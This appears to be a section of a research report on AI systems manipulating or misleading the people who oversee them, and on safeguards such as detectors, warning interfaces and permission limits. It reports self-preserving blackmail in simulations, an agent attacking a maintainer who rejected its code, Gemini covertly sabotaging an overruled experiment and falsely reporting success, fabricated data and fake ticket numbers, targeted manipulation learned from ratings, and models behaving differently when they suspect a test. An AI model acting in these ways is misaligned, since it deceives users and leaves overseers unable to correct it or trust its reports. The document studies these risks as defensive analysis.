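Blackmail is coercion more than persuasion, since the victim understands what is happening. But it is relevant here because the person under threat was the one who could switch the system off.

Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers had placed the secret and the threat side by side and left few milder options, and a model trained on many thrillers might simply have continued the plot. This objection is strong against using the results to predict how often workplace AI will blackmail people, but weaker against the more modest claim that safety training had not removed the behaviour. Companies also give agents access to real email, which contains plenty of secrets and plans.

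Events outside the laboratory also answer part of the objection. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much an owner's instructions shape an agent's actions, so this case is less clear than the one at AISI. But in neither case had an experimenter invented the maintainer for a scenario. Neither case involved a threat of shutdown, so the evidence that AI systems would use blackmail to protect themselves still comes from simulations.

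Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Lynch and colleagues therefore looked for new failures in newer models, and found one in which Gemini 3.1 Pro misled an overseer about AI safety research. In a fictional project at Google DeepMind, Gemini had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project lead overruled the objection and restricted where the model could post. Gemini then secretly disabled the part of the experiment it had objected to and reported that the run had completed successfully. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved files and whether the summary had left anything out.

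Those questions worked, unlike the BCG consultants' challenges to GPT-4, perhaps because they called for specific facts that she could check rather than a defence of a conclusion. One transcript is not enough evidence that such questions usually work.

Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario, and Kimi K2.6 in one. Ten other models never did, though many of them interfered and told the team, which left people able to overrule them. Twenty runs can miss this behavior, since a model that intervened covertly 14% of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of never doing so in 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models because they had refined the scenario on a few of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, while looking for failures.

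### Training on users' approval

Training can also produce manipulation without any conflict or difficult task. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models to earn good ratings from simulated users who wanted emotional support, practical advice or help with bookings. The models learned tactics such as claiming that a failed booking had gone through or encouraging a harmful habit. When only 2% of users were susceptible to such tactics, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with almost everyone else.

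An example shows why this outcome is unsurprising. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and manipulation raises their ratings by one point but lowers everyone else's by one point. Manipulating everybody then changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points, while manipulating only the susceptible users raises it by 0.02. Training that rewards higher ratings will tend to produce this targeted manipulation, despite the tiny gain, if the model can tell the two groups apart. If an evaluator tried the model with 50 randomly chosen users, there would be a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that it manipulated none of them.

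The study used simulated users and models that were small even in 2024, and developers don't normally train on ratings alone. A milder form of the problem reached the public in 2025. That April, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The model flattered users in general and did not target particular people for manipulation. The targeting in the earlier study is the worrying part for overseers, because a model that misled only the few reviewers who are easily swayed would have a good reputation among their colleagues.

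### Nearly 700 reported cases

The American news site Common Dreams reported in 2026 that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had collected thousands of posts on the social media platform X in which people described deceptive behaviour by AI systems in ordinary use. The centre identified nearly 700 incidents of "scheming" between October 2025 and March 2026, most of them with low stakes, and found that the behaviour had become almost five times as frequent over that period.

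The total combines several kinds of misbehaviour, so it doesn't show how many of the incidents involved influencing a person. In one case, Claude Code got Gemini to transcribe a video by falsely telling it that the user had a hearing impairment, so the target was another AI system. In another, a coding agent deceived its user by claiming to have fixed a fault and inventing data to support the claim, apparently to cover up a failure rather than to obtain anything. In the case closest to sustained manipulation, xAI's Grok falsely told a user for months that people were reviewing the user's suggested edits to its online encyclopedia, and made up ticket numbers and waiting times. Even this could have begun as an ordinary invented answer that the model kept elaborating, and a screenshot isn't enough to establish whether it served any aim.

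The collection also cannot give a rate, which would require dividing the number of incidents by the number of conversations in which one could have occurred. Suppose 100 of a million users posted about an incident in October, and 500 of five million did in March. Reports would have risen fivefold although each user's risk stayed the same. People also post what is startling or funny, and one widely shared example prompts others to look for their own. These effects inflate the count, but it also misses manipulation that people never notice. The collection is better suited to finding kinds of behaviour that should be tested properly. Its compilers want governments to use such reports in a similar way, as an early warning like the monitoring of disease outbreaks.

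Companies can search their own records instead. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests, training and other internal work. The scan found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and nothing else as serious or worse. An earlier scan of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four. The incidents can be compared with a known total of transcripts, but the larger scan began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed a model that misled the person it was working with. AISI also scanned around 40,000 of its own past transcripts for behaviour like that seen in July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

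### Propensity, and models that suspect a test

AISI's records of Mythos 5 leave little doubt that agents sometimes choose to deceive and pressure people who can refuse them something. There is less evidence that a system would try to influence its overseers for an aim of its own, and most of it comes from simulations. Whether the aim is the system's own may not matter much for many approval decisions. For example, the agent that sought the administrator role in Anthropic's cloud account needed no aim beyond its assignment.

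It is harder to establish how strong these tendencies are, because models increasingly recognise tests, which can distort results in both directions. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid if people could get hurt, so the test makes it look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's scenarios that the responses it was getting were fabricated, which makes its 32% rate of attempted attacks difficult to interpret. A model that recognises a test of its alignment may instead behave unusually well. In the 2025 blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when its reasoning treated the situation as real than when it treated it as a test.

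The same uncertainty applies to the improvement in Anthropic's newer models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the scenarios. Its successors did so much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is due to better alignment and how much to better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this. Models that suspect a test don't always behave well, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other model in the sabotage scenario, and it sabotaged the experiment in seven of the 12 runs where it did so and four of the eight where it did not.

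Models sometimes describe real situations as simulated. Mythos 5 did so in July, and OpenAI has found models doing so in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore informative even when the model describes the situation as simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count it as important evidence of misalignment.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test. Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 runs, which would normally suggest a true rate below about 1%. If it had recognised the test in 80% of those runs (an invented figure), only the other 60 would be good evidence of its conduct elsewhere, and the true rate could be as high as 5%. Evaluators can't reliably pick out those 60, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System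 Card* (2026) likewise acknowledges that an absence of observed failures in the company's own tests does not establish reliability across settings. Records of ordinary use largely avoid this difficulty, but whoever searches them has to recognise manipulation that its target may have missed.

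## What long use and the wider world show

Most participants in persuasion experiments talk to an AI system once, for a few minutes. Overseers may work with the same system every day for months, which gives it more time to win their trust or affection. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments long enough to look for this. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

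Some participants got a chatbot that behaved like a companion, and others got one that behaved like a tool. The researchers made both from the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1, by using a steering vector, which is a set of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations as it writes. Adding the vector made the model joke, describe feelings and experiences of its own, and show a personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They also varied the vector's strength to see how the effects changed. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

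### Growing attachment

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the companion-like chatbots 11 points more engaging than the tool-like ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. Participants had tired slightly of the companion-like chatbots and come to like the tool-like ones more.

Attachment grew over the same month. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended. These ratings rose by about two points a week for all the chatbots, and a little faster for the companion-like ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

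| Participants' ratings, from 0 to 100 | Companion-like minus tool-like, in points |
|---|---|
| How helpful the chatbot was | 0.2 (could easily be chance) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10.3 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Believing that AI systems are conscious | 4.9 |

People were therefore more attached to chatbots that they found no more useful. Four weeks with a friendly chatbot also made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health. The change in beliefs about consciousness recalls Blake Lemoine, who decided that the Google model he was testing was sentient. Most participants still didn't think AI systems were conscious, but a month of short conversations had moved the average. A single conversation had no detectable effect.

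At the end of the study, participants could leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. They had rated their sadness at the end of conversations at 66 on average, against 36 among those who left without a goodbye. Moderately friendly chatbots got the most goodbyes, but the most formal one also got many, so the friendly chatbots as a group didn't get significantly more than the formal ones. Some of the goodbyes were probably good manners, since many people say please and thank you to machines. However, the odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, which manners alone wouldn't explain. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two lengths of study, so other differences between the groups might explain the gap.

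Moderate friendliness produced the most attachment, and the friendliest setting put people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 leading models from 2023 to 2025 and found that models had become friendlier over time. A typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the unmodified Llama to the setting that produced the most attachment. For every 23 people who used a companion-like chatbot instead of a tool-like one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. When the conversations were also about personal matters instead of politics, the figure was one in 11.

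These effects are small, and no participant had to decide anything about the chatbot's future. Feeling sad when a conversation ends is very different from refusing to switch off a dangerous system. People who discussed personal matters also relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, and an engineer who talks to an agent about code all day is probably closer to the second group. The trial is therefore better evidence about how attached the public becomes to AI models than about how attached the staff who control them become, although the public can put pressure on those staff.

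### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI came under this kind of pressure after 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the models ChatGPT users could choose. OpenAI had withdrawn an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o that April. Many users protested online. Some described losing a friend, and others complained that the change had disrupted their work. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and the company restored it within days. Altman also promised plenty of notice before any later withdrawal.

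On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users campaigned again, but this time the company went ahead. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this could have been as many as 800,000 people, though probably fewer, because not all weekly users use it every day. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, since most ChatGPT users don't pay and had lost access in August.

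The first campaign therefore helped to keep a model available for about six more months. OpenAI had not presented the withdrawal as an urgent safety measure, and restoring the model pleased paying customers, so it's hard to say whether a company would back down over a model it considered dangerous. No one knows how many of the protesters were emotionally attached to GPT-4o and how many just preferred it for their work.

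The case still shows that users' attachment to a model can influence a developer's decision about it, even when the model doesn't intend this. There is no evidence that GPT-4o tried to stay available. It wrote replies that people liked, some of them became attached to it, and they objected when OpenAI took it away. A misaligned system could benefit from the same kind of loyalty without seeking it.

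### Signs of harm in ordinary conversations

Attachment is only one way long use might weaken people's judgment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for others in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered when their beliefs are false, or when their moral judgments or actions don't reflect their own values. An AI can create a risk of disempowerment by confirming someone's delusion, telling them whether their partner is a bad person, or making personal decisions for them.

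To protect privacy, AI models did most of the reading. A small Claude model first filtered out conversations that had little to do with the subject, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on such a short scale.

The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. People seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 in the sample) and to have acted against their own values in 0.018% (roughly 270). These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

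Some people came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of them. Others sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and told Claude things like "it wasn't me". Claude seldom invented the false belief. More often, the user already suspected something, kept asking for confirmation, and got it from Claude. This is sycophancy more than persuasion, and it differs from a system steering people towards an aim of its own. Sycophancy could still mislead an evaluator who kept asking for confirmation that a model was safe.

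Software work made up around 40% of the conversations. Fewer than 1% of these software conversations carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. But the study was not designed to find the kind of influence that matters most to technical overseers. Its first filter removed purely technical exchanges, and its definitions concern delusions and personal values. It would mostly not have counted cases like those in Anthropic's farm trial, where professional analysts unknowingly adopted their agent's preferred method.

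Users rated the risky conversations more favourably than average, even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A company that relied on ratings to find harmful influence could therefore miss much of it, or even mistake it for good service.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. They also increased within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't be the whole explanation. However, the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people complain about mistakes, and other kinds of conversation make up more of the rated set. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to any one cause.

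The researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. They examined each conversation separately, so they could usually detect regret only if the person returned to the same conversation to express it. Someone who never recognised the harm would have said nothing. Classification errors could also make the figures too high. If Claude Opus wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 5,000, that would account for about 300 of the 720 apparent cases of false belief. The rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude for one company's consumer chatbot.

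### Little sign of mass persuasion

Tadepalli found very little evidence that AI helped campaigns win in the 2026 American midterm elections, even though AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, yet they did badly, and in key races the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points.

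This evidence is weaker than it seems. Most of the impressive experimental results come from conversations with AI, not from advertisements made with it. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, so a larger polling error could hide a persuasive effect.

A campaign that used chatbots to text voters provides a more informative result. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those kept talking for an hour or more. The campaign therefore held long conversations with only two or three of every 1,000 voters it contacted. Those few gave the chatbot far more time than people gave in the experiments, which suggests that the hard part was starting a conversation. These figures don't show whether the chatbot changed their votes.

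According to Tadepalli, foreign influence campaigns have done no better. OpenAI's first report on the misuse of its models described five such operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far propaganda spreads. Many operations got no replies from other people, so they used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

Simon thinks getting someone's attention is harder than writing a persuasive message, and changing a settled view is harder still. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is probably modest because reaching people still costs money, even though AI can write a message for almost nothing.

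Linch worries about future systems but rates current ones as somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional persuader in persuasiveness. Linch gives more weight to their apparent lack of influence in the world than to the experiments.

One of Linch's examples points the other way. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of human users. Some lied to persuade people, for instance by posing as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. In an earlier OpenAI test, where paid contractors rated arguments of the same kind, GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile.

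The persuasion on Reddit happened outside a laboratory, but the readers had asked for counterarguments, so the AI accounts didn't have to compete for their attention. In that respect the forum resembles both a laboratory experiment and human oversight of AI.

### Which explanations apply to overseers

AI persuasion is weak in politics largely because it is hard to get people's attention, but that does little to protect overseers, whose job includes reading what the agent sends them. They may not read it carefully, though. Temple Law's *bots facts and persuasion* (2025) quotes a reply from David Rand, one of the researchers on the *Science* study, who believes that facts and evidence work best on people who are paying attention and that others have to be reached in other ways. A manager reading a safety report before a release may be attentive enough for facts to work. A supervisor with approval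 fatigue probably isn't, but may approve a request without any persuasion.

Trust is the next explanation. Tadepalli points out that participants in experiments treat the AI as trustworthy by default, whereas people online have reason to suspect an unknown account. An overseer has less reason to suspect an assistant that the company chose and that has usually been right. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, expects people to trust models less if the models start inventing facts. That should limit the influence of a system that is often wrong, but not of one that slants only a little of its advice.

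The open-source maintainer who refused Mythos 5's malicious code in July 2026 shows that wariness can work. But the maintainer was dealing with strangers, and maintainers expect some of them to be hostile. The same person might be less wary of a coding assistant they used every day.

Simon's point about settled views applies to some decisions more than others. Few employees have a firm opinion on which cloud role a billing report needs, so an agent that asks for too much access meets little resistance. But more than half of the software practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they would never grant an agent the highest level of access. An agent would have more trouble talking them out of that rule, at least if it asked openly.

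In an election, each side's messages also have to compete with the other side's. An overseer who hears only from the agent could think of objections themselves, but people seem less inclined to do this with a machine than with a person.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but an AI model wrote all the replies and argued against their original opinion. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. The effect may be smaller at work, since an overseer has more reason to argue than someone chatting about exercise. But the belief that arguing with a machine is pointless is reasonable, and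 engineers may share it.

Release decisions usually involve more people, including evaluators, security staff and sometimes outside testers. Competing views weaken political persuasion, and they could also protect oversight here if the people who hold them got their information independently. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* warns that an AI system could influence a person, their allies and the information they see. The essay adds that people have been bad at changing their minds when those they trust agree with one another.

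Slow adoption may also explain why AI persuasion is hard to find in politics. Tadepalli found only a few campaigns that used chatbots to canvass voters, so the technology may not have been tried much. Slow adoption does not protect people who supervise AI agents, because they already use them. It may still protect legislators and regulators who make little use of AI, but that protection will shrink as they use it more.

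The sceptics' evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will soon sway whole electorates, but a much weaker reason to think that overseers are safe. Of the obstacles to persuasion in politics, settled rules and independent colleagues are the two most likely to protect overseers as well, and an organisation can lose both without noticing. However, nothing in the political record suggests that overseers are being misled now. The case for concern about them rests on experiments and a few incidents.

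### Manipulation that nobody reports

The AI Security Institute lists recent cases in which people used AI to influence others. State-linked groups have built false identities with it to get hired as IT workers at Western companies, and extremist groups have used it to expand their recruitment. The institute notes that such examples show a risk but not how effective the influence is. The fake job applicants matter here because a company that hires one may give them access to its systems, though reports tend to describe the applicants who were caught.

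Failed manipulation is generally easier to notice than successful manipulation. Suppose AI systems make 1,000 attempts to manipulate people and 100 succeed, and people notice and report 20% of the failures but only 2% of the successes. There would be 180 reports of failures and two of successes. Anyone who studied the reports would conclude that about 1% of attempts succeed, when 10% do. These numbers are invented, but several findings suggest that the difference in reporting is real. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them, and shoppers in the trial of sponsored recommendations rarely noticed the steering.

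Complete transcripts would only partly solve this problem. They might show that an agent recommended something and a person agreed, but not what the person would have done otherwise. In the farm trial, Herdağdelen and colleagues could measure the agent's influence only because they had chosen its position by coin flip. A company could get some of the same information by randomly assigning different models to similar teams and comparing what the teams approve. A large difference would show that at least one model was influencing decisions, even if nobody on the teams had noticed. The comparison would not reveal influence that both models exerted in the same direction.

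## Why technical safeguards may not be enough, and what they can do

People often can't tell when an AI system has influenced them, which may be a reason to fix the system instead of relying on them to notice. The opposing view is that the response should be mainly human factors and governance, with technical measures supporting them. Hardly anyone seems to defend that view in those terms, though several works come close.

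Burtell and Woodside considered bans, labels, truthful AI and legal remedies, and concluded that none would be airtight and that individuals and governments would have to take active steps. But they also wanted research into technical solutions, and they didn't rank one kind of solution above the other. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies methods from safety engineering to an AI company that uses coding agents internally. It treats control of those agents as depending on more than the model's behaviour, and recommends combining model tests with analysis of the whole organisation. The BCG researchers, whose work Walsh describes, think that keeping a human in the loop is not enough, but they propose both staff training and AI judges.

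The stronger claim therefore has to be argued from four premises. The first is that the weak point is a human decision, which a safeguard inside the model doesn't control. Gausen gives the example of a model's weights being copied out, where influencing a person could be the critical step. The second is that honest but slanted advice looks like good advice, so software has nothing to detect. The third is that a model uses the same skill to persuade people as to explain things to them, which makes that skill hard to remove. The fourth is that a safeguard in one developer's model does not bind other developers.

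### Training and testing models

Developers train a model not to manipulate people by scoring its replies and making replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people or from another AI model that follows written rules. El-Sayed and colleagues warned in 2024 that people often don't notice manipulation, so human raters may miss it or even reward it. Later studies support the warning. Small models trained on simulated users' ratings learned to target susceptible users, and real users of Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. Using an AI judge avoids some of this problem, but AI judges can change a correct verdict after one weak hint.

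Training can still change a model's behaviour a lot. A later version of Gemini 2.5, for example, was much less willing to argue for extreme views. A rater can easily recognise an argument for joining ISIS, but it is much harder to notice that an agent's account of why it needs a particular cloud role is selective.

There is good experimental evidence that persuading and explaining are largely the same skill. Telling models to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive than telling them to use stories or moral appeals. A model needs the same ability to explain to an engineer why a server failed, so removing its ability to change people's minds would make it much less useful.

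Guilt, false urgency and invented supporters explain nothing, so a developer could train a model to avoid them without making it much less useful. But this might do little to reduce the model's influence. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, giving GPT-4o a list of manipulative tactics did not reliably make it more influential, although it may already have been using many of them.

Developers could also train models to tell the truth. Burtell and Woodside describe a narrow version of this aim, in which a model avoids statements it could have recognised as probably false, and a broad version, in which it also avoids misleading people with true statements. The broad version would protect people better but is harder to achieve. An agent that reported two real errors and left out the safer cloud role would meet only the narrow standard. Rewarding honesty, meaning that a model's statements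 match its beliefs, could backfire by favouring models that hold convenient false beliefs and report them sincerely.

Tests can help developers check whether training has worked. In Make Me Say, a game that OpenAI used as a test in 2023, one AI system plays a person, and another tries to get it to say a secret word without making it suspicious. Developers can run such tests thousands of times at little cost, but a simulated person may be easier or harder to fool than a real one. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore recommended tests with people as well, and were developing one in which a model tries to get someone to download a harmless fake virus.

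Google DeepMind (2026), which ran its own tests with people, explained that such testing is difficult because researchers have to measure subtle changes in how people think and act, and these vary heavily with topic, culture and context. The company did not test requests for system access, so its results are weak evidence of how an engineer would respond to one. A misaligned system would also act without instructions, and might behave better if it recognised that it was being tested. Even a good test only protects people if someone acts on the result, and those who decide whether to delay a release may have to rely on a summary that an AI system wrote.

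### Detecting manipulation during a conversation

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as manipulative and harmless. A developer can use one to block replies, warn the reader or provide scores for training. According to El-Sayed and colleagues, some classifiers for harmful text have performed well with only 80 labelled examples, and Google's Jigsaw unit has built classifiers for fearmongering and scapegoating.

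Subtler manipulation is harder to detect. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash play both assistants and users in eight situations. Some assistants had instructions to lead the user to a worse decision. One simulated user was deciding whether to report misconduct at work. The assistant compared him favourably to his father, warned that he might end up in a dead-end job, and suggested a milder course that would protect his career and his dog's food supply.

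When the detector had to answer yes or no, it almost never accused an honest assistant, but it missed 73% of the manipulative ones. When the researchers had it score each assistant from 0 to 10 and used a threshold of 2, it missed 20%. They seem to have picked the threshold that worked best on these conversations, so it may do worse on new ones. Assistants that planned their approach in advance got more compliance from the simulated users but lower manipulation scores, so the detector was least sensitive to the assistants that manipulated most successfully.

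Lower thresholds also tend to produce more false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are manipulative, and a detector catches 80% of them but flags 1% of the honest ones. It would raise 80 correct alarms and 999 false ones. More than nine in ten alarms would be wrong, and people would probably learn to ignore them.

Correct warnings seem to help. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 American adults ask a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden aim, such as nudging people towards risky investments. About half the participants used it with an interface called DISARM, which interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. DISARM also tagged each manipulative reply with the kind of pressure it used (emotional, cognitive or social). Participants could click on a reply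 to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the aim it might serve.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM but only 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. DISARM also made people much more suspicious of the chatbot's intentions. It reduced their willingness to act on the advice too, but by less. Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the results don't show how people would respond to false alarms. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the tags from that of the opening notice, which might have made people wary on its own.

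DISARM took the information for its tags from the chatbot, so it didn't have to detect anything. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic to use, if any, and which aim the tactic would serve, and DISARM displayed that plan. Nobody could count on a misaligned system to provide such a plan.

Smith and colleagues also tried to detect manipulation from the text alone, but abandoned the attempt. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and measured how well they agreed with a statistic called kappa:

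κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two people each flagged half the replies, they would agree on 50% by chance, so a kappa of 0.4 would mean that they agreed on 70%. The two researchers' kappa was 0.35 to 0.49, and an AI classifier's agreement with them was 0.01 to 0.11. A better classifier may be possible, but developers lack a reliable standard to train it on when trained people disagree this much about what counts as manipulation.

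Tags like these might not have helped the analysts in Anthropic's farm trial, because their agent argued honestly and there may have been no tactic to tag. The analysts needed to know that the agent had a fixed position. A developer could look for natural leanings by running the same task many times, and the farm agent's own leanings were easy to see this way. Slanted advice is therefore much harder to tell from good advice in a single conversation than across thousands of them.

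### Changing how advice reaches people

A label, either a visible notice or a hidden signature that software can recognise, tells people that a machine wrote a text. Burtell and Woodside thought that labels would solve only some problems, because people might be persuaded even if they knew they were dealing with AI. Later experiments support this. In one, AI systems persuaded voters who knew that the systems would try to persuade them. In another, people argued back less when they thought they were talking to a chatbot.

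Labelling AI output probably does little for an overseer, who usually knows that the agent is a machine. A label might have helped the open-source maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured through fake identities, but an agent that invents people can't be relied on to label them. Labels might be more useful to managers higher up in an organisation, who could use them to see which parts of a safety report the system under review had written.

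Providers could also limit the speed and length of replies, which removed the AI systems' lead over coached debaters in one experiment. This measure has the advantage of not requiring anyone to decide which arguments are manipulative. But requests for approval are already short, and one plausible sentence may be enough to win approval. Someone repairing a failing server might also switch to a faster tool if each answer took a minute and a half.

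One safeguard would require an agent to give the case against its own recommendation. People seldom ask for it. The participants who had DISARM sent the chatbot 1,927 messages, but asked for a balanced or alternative view in only 5.5% of them and for sources or proof in 1.1%. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance at all. The software would therefore have to give the other side unprompted. A slanted agent could still choose weak objections and leave out the serious one. A different model could write the objections instead, if it didn't share the first model's leanings.

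The BCG researchers also suggest asking a model for neutral, academic replies instead of confident stories, and checking facts outside the chat. El-Sayed and colleagues consider such instructions to a model easy to give and worth using, but fragile, and see no principled reason to expect them to work reliably. A neutral, academic reply might be more persuasive if it contained more facts.

The agent could also ask for the user's view before giving its own, which might counter anchoring. The evidence so far is indirect and not very encouraging. In the farm trial, analysts who had already stated a view often gave it up when the agent disagreed. Recording a view first would at least let someone else see that it had changed, and ask why. The main drawback is that this takes time, and busy people may type the first thing that comes to mind just to get the agent's answer.

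### Limiting permissions

Limits on permissions can work even if nobody notices the manipulation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes an agent's affordances (the resources available to it) from its permissions (what it may do with them). For example, an agent might have access to a social media site but permission only to read posts. The playbook recommends restricting both to what the task strictly requires, and reviewing the restrictions regularly and whenever the risk changes.

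Companies can do this without knowing how persuasive or misaligned a system is. Researchers still disagree about which abilities would let an AI system escape human control, and how strong they would have to be. It is much easier to check whether an agent can spend money or create cloud accounts.

In one of the playbook's examples, OpenAI had trained its agent Operator to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as purchases. A user told it only to find the cheapest option, and it bought something without asking. Training had presumably made such a purchase less likely, but withholding access to any means of payment would have prevented it.

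Permission limits also reduce the number of decisions that can go badly wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 independent approvals, blocking dangerous actions in all but 100 of them would cut the chance of at least one failure from 63% to about 1%. The actual benefit could be smaller, because a persuasive system might concentrate on the few people who can still grant what it needs.

Limiting an AI agent's permissions is the best technical safeguard when the weak point is a human decision, because it removes most of the dangerous decisions from everyday work. But somebody still sets the limits and can relax them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions, or may get around the limits in ways nobody has foreseen. It also predicts that economic pressure to loosen the limits will grow, since an agent with fewer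 permissions can do less. A company might therefore grant too much access even if nobody is manipulated. The playbook recommends rejecting AI altogether for a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

Companies can also monitor what agents do with their access. Monitoring still depends on people, because someone usually has to decide what an alarm means and whether to stop the system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* finds that delays can make sound interventions ineffective, and that ordinary variation in daily work can gradually make safeguards less accurate and less independent of one another. In the July 2026 hacking test, AISI's staff noticed the problem only after three days.

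### The case for fixing the model

Technical measures have the advantage of scale, since one model can serve millions of people. Suppose, hypothetically, that a million users each face one manipulation attempt a year and that 1% of these attempts succeed, for a total of 10,000. A model update that prevented a tenth of those successes would stop 1,000. A training course that halved the success rate for 50,000 of the users would stop 250. A course would have to be far more effective than an update to make up for reaching so many fewer people.

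Software also doesn't get tired. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, the automated check would miss 110 of 1,000 dangerous commands, and the paid testers would miss 864. If the testers reviewed everything that got past the check, and the two missed commands independently of each other, about 95 would still get through, so human review would add very little. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and the result may not apply to a plausible request supported by misleading reasons.

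Developers can also correct a model much faster than anyone can change people's habits. When OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering update to GPT-4o, users didn't have to learn anything. No similar update can correct human judgment, or the decline in attention that Anthropic's testers showed during a long session.

An update depends on people at the developer recognising the flaw and deciding to fix it, and a mistake in the update would reach every user at once. People who run their own copy of an open-weight model may never install updates. Burtell and Woodside consider the spread of such models a significant obstacle to almost any restriction on AI. Further training can also remove safeguards, as it did with GPT-4o in FAR.AI's study.

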